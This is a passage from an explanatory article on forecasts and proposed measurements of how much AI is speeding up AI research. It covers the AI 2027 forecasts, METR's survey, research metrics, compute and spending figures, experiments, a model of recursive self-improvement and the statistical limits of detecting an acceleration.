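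The group made two other forecasts, from time horizons and from company revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes the agreement as some reason for confidence. But the three forecasts depend on the same people's judgement, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs for it.

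The AI Futures Project estimates that the progress multiplier is much lower than the coding uplift because compute is limited, so even a correct forecast of coding uplift would not show how much faster overall AI progress would be.

### METR's survey on a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different group about a similar acceleration. The group consisted of eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have unusually good records on general forecasting questions. They estimated how likely it was that, over some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow three times as fast as it did in 2018–2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

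The multipliers in *AI 2027* would meet this condition. If each one holds until the next date in the scenario, and ordinary progress continues at its 2018–2024 pace, OpenBrain makes more than six years' worth of progress in the two years ending in September 2027. More than half of that progress comes in the last four months. A forecaster could therefore agree with the scenario up to the spring of 2027 and still answer METR's question with a low probability.

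It would be difficult to tell whether the threefold acceleration had happened, because someone would have to judge when an older model's methods, given more compute and about three months of adaptation, would match a newer model. No single benchmark covers a wide enough range of abilities, so METR imagined a panel of experts who would use their judgement to compare the models' economic value. Both groups of forecasters thought that progress in post-training was the most likely to speed up, and that growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much.

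METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median forecast rose from 8% to 18%, and the experts' rose from 20% to 20.5%. With so few participants, such small differences mean little, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected that by 2027. The surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

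## Proposed measurements and experiments

Forecasters disagree about future acceleration partly because nobody has measured how much AI speeds up research today. Several groups have proposed ways to measure this. A useful measurement has to separate AI help from other causes of faster progress, such as more chips, more staff or a better training method.

### What the rival explanations predict

The table shows what outsiders should expect to see if only one thing changed at a time.

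| Explanation | Release interval | Gain per generation | Algorithmic efficiency | Training compute per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI help with research | Shorter or unchanged | Larger if the interval is unchanged | Grows faster | No change needed |
| More compute | Shorter or unchanged | Larger if the interval is unchanged | Grows somewhat faster, because of extra experiments | Higher, unless the chips go to finishing sooner |
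| More staff | Shorter or unchanged | Larger if the interval is unchanged | Grows faster | No change needed |
| New training method | Unchanged | One or more unusually large gains | Jumps | Could rise or fall |
| Smaller releases | Shorter | Smaller | Grows as before | Lower, if models share a base |

Smaller releases are the easiest explanation to rule out, because they leave the gain per year unchanged. Figures for training compute would help identify the effect of extra chips. A new method is harder to rule out, because it can bring more than a single jump. Reasoning models brought a jump followed by about two years of faster gains.

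AI help and extra staff have identical rows in the table, so even perfectly accurate data on finished models can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires information from inside the laboratory about who or what did the work.

### Money, time and staff

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI's role in research. Some concern safety and oversight, and several others describe how a laboratory spends its money and its researchers' time.

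One proposed measurement is the capital share, which is spending on research compute divided by all research spending. It should rise if agents take over work that people used to do, but it also changes with the size of training runs and the price of chips. Suppose a laboratory spends $600 million on compute and $400 million on staff and other costs, a capital share of 60%. If it moves $100 million from staff to compute for running agents, the share rises to 70%. If it instead keeps its staff and spends another $600 million on a larger training run, the share rises to 75% without any automation. If chip prices halve and it buys the same amount of compute as before, the share falls to 43%.

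A breakdown of compute use would help separate these cases. Laboratories already track their chips closely, and software could label each job as training, experiments, testing, internal use of agents or customer use. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal use with customer use, so that growth of the whole company isn't mistaken for automation. This comparison can also mislead, because if a new model needs half the compute for each task, agents could do more research while their share of compute falls.

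One proposal is to track how researchers spend their time, using software that classifies what is on their screens. It would distinguish work such as designing experiments and reading papers from prompting AI and checking its output. A shift towards prompting and checking would be good evidence that research is being automated but poor evidence that it is getting faster, because METR's first trial found such a shift among programmers who were slower with AI. The software would also miss thinking done away from the screen and any change in how tiring the work is.

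Changes in headcount are also hard to interpret. A laboratory might need fewer researchers once AI does much of their work, but before full automation, AI can make each researcher more valuable, which is a reason to hire more. Chan and colleagues would also track whether the gap between the most and least productive researchers widens, as it might if some people use AI much better than others. They suggest measuring performance partly by the number of code changes, which agents can inflate.

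Staff surveys have produced some suspiciously high figures, but they can also produce figures that are too low. People may leave out a task that AI has taken over completely because they no longer think of it as part of their job. They may also get used to the tools and expect more from them.

A larger problem is that research speed may not rise in proportion to the share of work that is automated. Suppose AI does 90% of the work a hundred times as fast and people still do the rest at the old speed. By Amdahl's law, the whole job goes about 9 times as fast. If AI then speeds up the last 10% by the same factor, the whole job goes 100 times as fast, provided there are enough chips. That last step multiplies the speed by about 11, but the metric would rise only from 90% to 100%.

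### Figures that laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for three main kinds of data missing from their economic model: the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories, how research spending is divided, and direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced.

The most useful figure may be the training compute of models released since 2024. By one calibration, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a model that scores 9 points more than its predecessor represents a fourfold increase in effective compute. If the laboratory doubled its training compute, better methods account for the other doubling, but if it quadrupled its training compute, better methods contributed nothing. Outsiders often can't tell which happened.

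Training compute alone would not be enough evidence, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also want efficiency estimates at several model sizes and separate figures for post-training.

Spending shares matter because research effort combines inputs that grow at different rates. If $S_i$ is the share of spending on input $i$ and $g_i$ is that input's growth rate, effort grows at the rate

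$$g_R = \sum_i S_i\, g_i$$

The inputs are people, experimental compute and the compute that runs research agents. The formula assumes that a laboratory divides its money so that another dollar spent on any of the three would bring the same progress. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the agents' share. Outsiders usually know only a laboratory's total headcount, which includes sales staff and lawyers.

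A laboratory could instead publish its total research spending together with an index of the prices it pays. No standard index fits, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not. Suppose compute accounts for 60% of spending and wages for the rest. In one year, total spending triples, compute becomes 30% cheaper, and wages rise by 10%. Prices have then fallen by about 16% overall, so research effort has grown about 3.6-fold. If efficiency also tripled, the return to research would be 0.86, compared with 1 if price changes were ignored.

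### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that better records might not be enough. They estimated the return to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, partly by counting published papers. Their central estimates were above 1, the threshold for a software explosion, but the ranges included values below 1.

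The counts leave out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections used in language models, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. Figures for company staff and chips also leave out university research. Research inputs have probably grown more slowly in universities, so including universities would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimated return.

The choice of model matters even more. Ho and Whitfill find that all their estimates fall by a factor of three, to below 1, if extra labour can only partly make up for a fixed supply of chips. They also point out that the standard model sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so with enough researchers it would allow years of progress in five minutes, before anyone could finish an experiment.

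One proposed experiment is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. If groups with a tenth of the chips found nearly as much, a shortage of chips would be a weak reason to expect AI to speed up research only slightly. Random assignment matters because laboratories normally give more compute to their best people and most promising projects.

Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well, which would show directly how far it can replace compute. Existing estimates are inconclusive, with Whitfill and Wu's estimates of the elasticity of substitution ranging from roughly zero to 2.58. Extra people would be expensive, so a laboratory could give teams extra agents instead, which would also test more directly what AI labour adds. However, teams share code and discoveries, so a team with few resources could benefit from what a better-equipped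 team found. Ten times the agents might also help one team more than they would help a whole laboratory, where many teams could end up pursuing the same ideas.

Another experiment would measure how much progress comes from better data and how much from better algorithms. A laboratory could train small models with every combination of old or new data and old or new algorithms. Ho and Whitfill think a software explosion would be less likely if data accounted for most of the gain.

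The second experiment would test whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as a crux in the debate about an intelligence explosion. Testing it at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations could afford.

A reader commenting on a copy of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. The reader would rather study what stops AI from doing researchers' actual tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty in learning on the job. Such studies would help predict when AI could do the work, but not how much it would then speed up research.

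### A survey of managers and a trial between models

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. This is much cheaper than changing the managers' budgets. The answer about doubling both shows how progress responds when neither input holds back the other. Comparing it with the other two answers shows how much a shortage of either input limits progress.

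Doubling staff is too small a change to distinguish most values of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Suppose the two have equal weights and managers expect 60% more progress from doubling both. They should then expect 22% more from doubling staff alone if the elasticity is 0.5, and 29% more if it is 2. Few managers could reliably tell those apart. With ten times the staff, they should expect about 50% more progress if the elasticity is 0.5 and 170% more if it is 2, but no manager has seen such an increase with compute held fixed. The survey could still detect an extreme case in which extra staff would achieve nothing without extra chips.

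Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of how much more productive researchers become as models improve. Existing trials compare working with AI to working without it, but this one could give some researchers a new model and others an older one. It would measure the step in the feedback loop that is still unmeasured, and it would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, because nobody would have to work without AI.

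A trial would need to compare models with widely separated ECI scores. One calibration puts the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% rise in research effort per ECI point, compared with a recent estimate of 9%. If the models were one point apart, the trial would have to distinguish 15% from 9%, which METR's second trial could not have done, since even its larger group had a confidence interval 24 percentage points wide. If they were five points apart, the same rates would multiply research effort by 2.0 or 1.5, which would be easier to distinguish. Even then, the trial would measure only people's output, not the speed of research as a whole.

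### Measuring the cycle itself

None of the 14 metrics records how long a model takes to make, and neither do the data requests. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, does include the duration of the development cycle among the quantities to measure. His theoretical model asks whether a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next cycle. The answer depends on the ratio

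$$R = \frac{\text{productivity gain} \times \text{share of the gain that survives}}{\text{rise in research difficulty}}$$

The productivity gain is how much a small improvement in AI would help research if nothing got in the way. Some of it is lost when people reject the AI's work or a discovery never makes it into the next model. The threshold is 1, as in the similar condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived independently.

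The ratio $R$ does not include the length of the cycle, so a laboratory with $R$ below 1 can't create self-sustaining acceleration just by working through its cycles faster. When $R$ is above 1, an improvement can grow no faster than $\ln R/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the length of the cycle, however much research the laboratory does. With $R$ at 1.5, an extra gain would take at least ten months to double on a six-month cycle and at least five months on a three-month cycle.

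More chips or staff can speed up progress in this model without changing $R$. A laboratory could also pass the threshold and at first seem to be having only an unusually productive year. Burtsev therefore wants to measure whether each gain in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next. He would define research ability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, at constant prices.

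Measuring one company might not be enough. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal ratio of 0.6, and discoveries from the other add 0.5 to each. Neither would keep accelerating alone, but together they would, because their combined ratio is 1.1. So far this is only theoretical. Burtsev chose his parameters, including a six-month cycle, for illustration, and says that direct evidence does not yet establish the values of the most important ones.

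Under one definition, the cycle ends when an improvement starts to help researchers, which may be months before a public release. To measure this cycle, a laboratory would have to record when work on each model began, when training started and finished, when researchers first used the model, and when it went on sale. These dates would show whether a shorter release interval came from faster work or from overlapping projects.

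### How large a change would show up

Even with a perfect record of releases, a small acceleration would be hard to detect. From a baseline of 15 ECI points a year, doubling the rate would add 7.5 points over six months, but a 20% increase would add only 1.5. Claude Fable 5's score moved by that much between two editions of the index, even though the model hadn't changed.

The table estimates how long the extra gain would take to exceed the margin of error. It assumes that the first and last models each have an error of about ±3.25 points, as Fable 5 does, and that the two errors are independent. The difference between the two models then has a 90% margin of error of about 4.6 points.

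| Rise in the rate of gain | Extra points after six months | Time to exceed the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 18 months |
| 50% | 3.8 | 7 months |
| 70% | 5.3 | 5 months |
| 100% | 7.5 | 4 months |

The chance of a clear result is only about even at the times in the last column. Uncertainty about the old rate would lengthen the wait, while errors that affect both scores equally would shorten it. The 70% row matches METR's guess about how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. An effect of that size should be visible within a year, but the scores would not show that AI caused it.

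Public estimates of algorithmic efficiency are even less precise. If efficiency now triples each year, doubling the rate of progress would mean ninefold annual growth. Published estimates of the current rate range from threefold to tenfold, a wider gap than the change we would be trying to detect. A laboratory that knows its own training compute could estimate the rate much more precisely.

A company can record the time between its model generations exactly, but it has few cycles to compare. If a cycle shortened from twelve months to ten, two or three more models would not be enough to tell a trend from luck. Recording how long each stage takes would give more data, because companies run many more experiments and rounds of post-training than complete cycles.

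### Secrecy and flattering figures

The figures that laboratories could publish most comfortably tend to be the least informative about research speed. Chan and colleagues rate each metric for how practical it is and how much competitors could learn from it.

| Metric | Feasibility | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | High | Low |
| Compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
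| Researchers' time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Capital share | High | Moderate |
| Headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute | Moderate to high | High |

Many companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024, though the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the most important event, a speedup at a single laboratory. If five laboratories each gained 15 points a year and one of them doubled its pace, the average pace would rise by only 20%.

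Companies also have reasons to distort what they report. A company that wants customers or recruits may publish its best efficiency figures and leave out weak results. One that fears regulation may understate how much research AI does. Researchers may play down AI's part in an important decision to protect their reputations.

Regular reporting would help, because a company that has committed to a metric and a schedule can't delay publication until its figures look good. Anthropic plans to report its R&D Automation Index regularly. Comparing companies would also require common definitions. If one laboratory counts an agent's failed experiment as research and another counts it as waste, their figures will differ even if they work in the same way. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect some of the data using a standard method, for example by surveying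 staff.

Outside evaluators with access to a company's accounts, payroll and chip logs could confirm when a training run started, how many researchers worked on a model and how much compute AI agents used. Companies keep these records for other purposes, which makes them harder to tailor to a report on AI. Tax rules already define research spending, which would make companies' accounts easier to compare. No log records how long the same model would have taken without AI, so evaluators could check an estimate of that only if the company had run an experiment. They would need to confirm that it assigned people or chips at random and reported every result.
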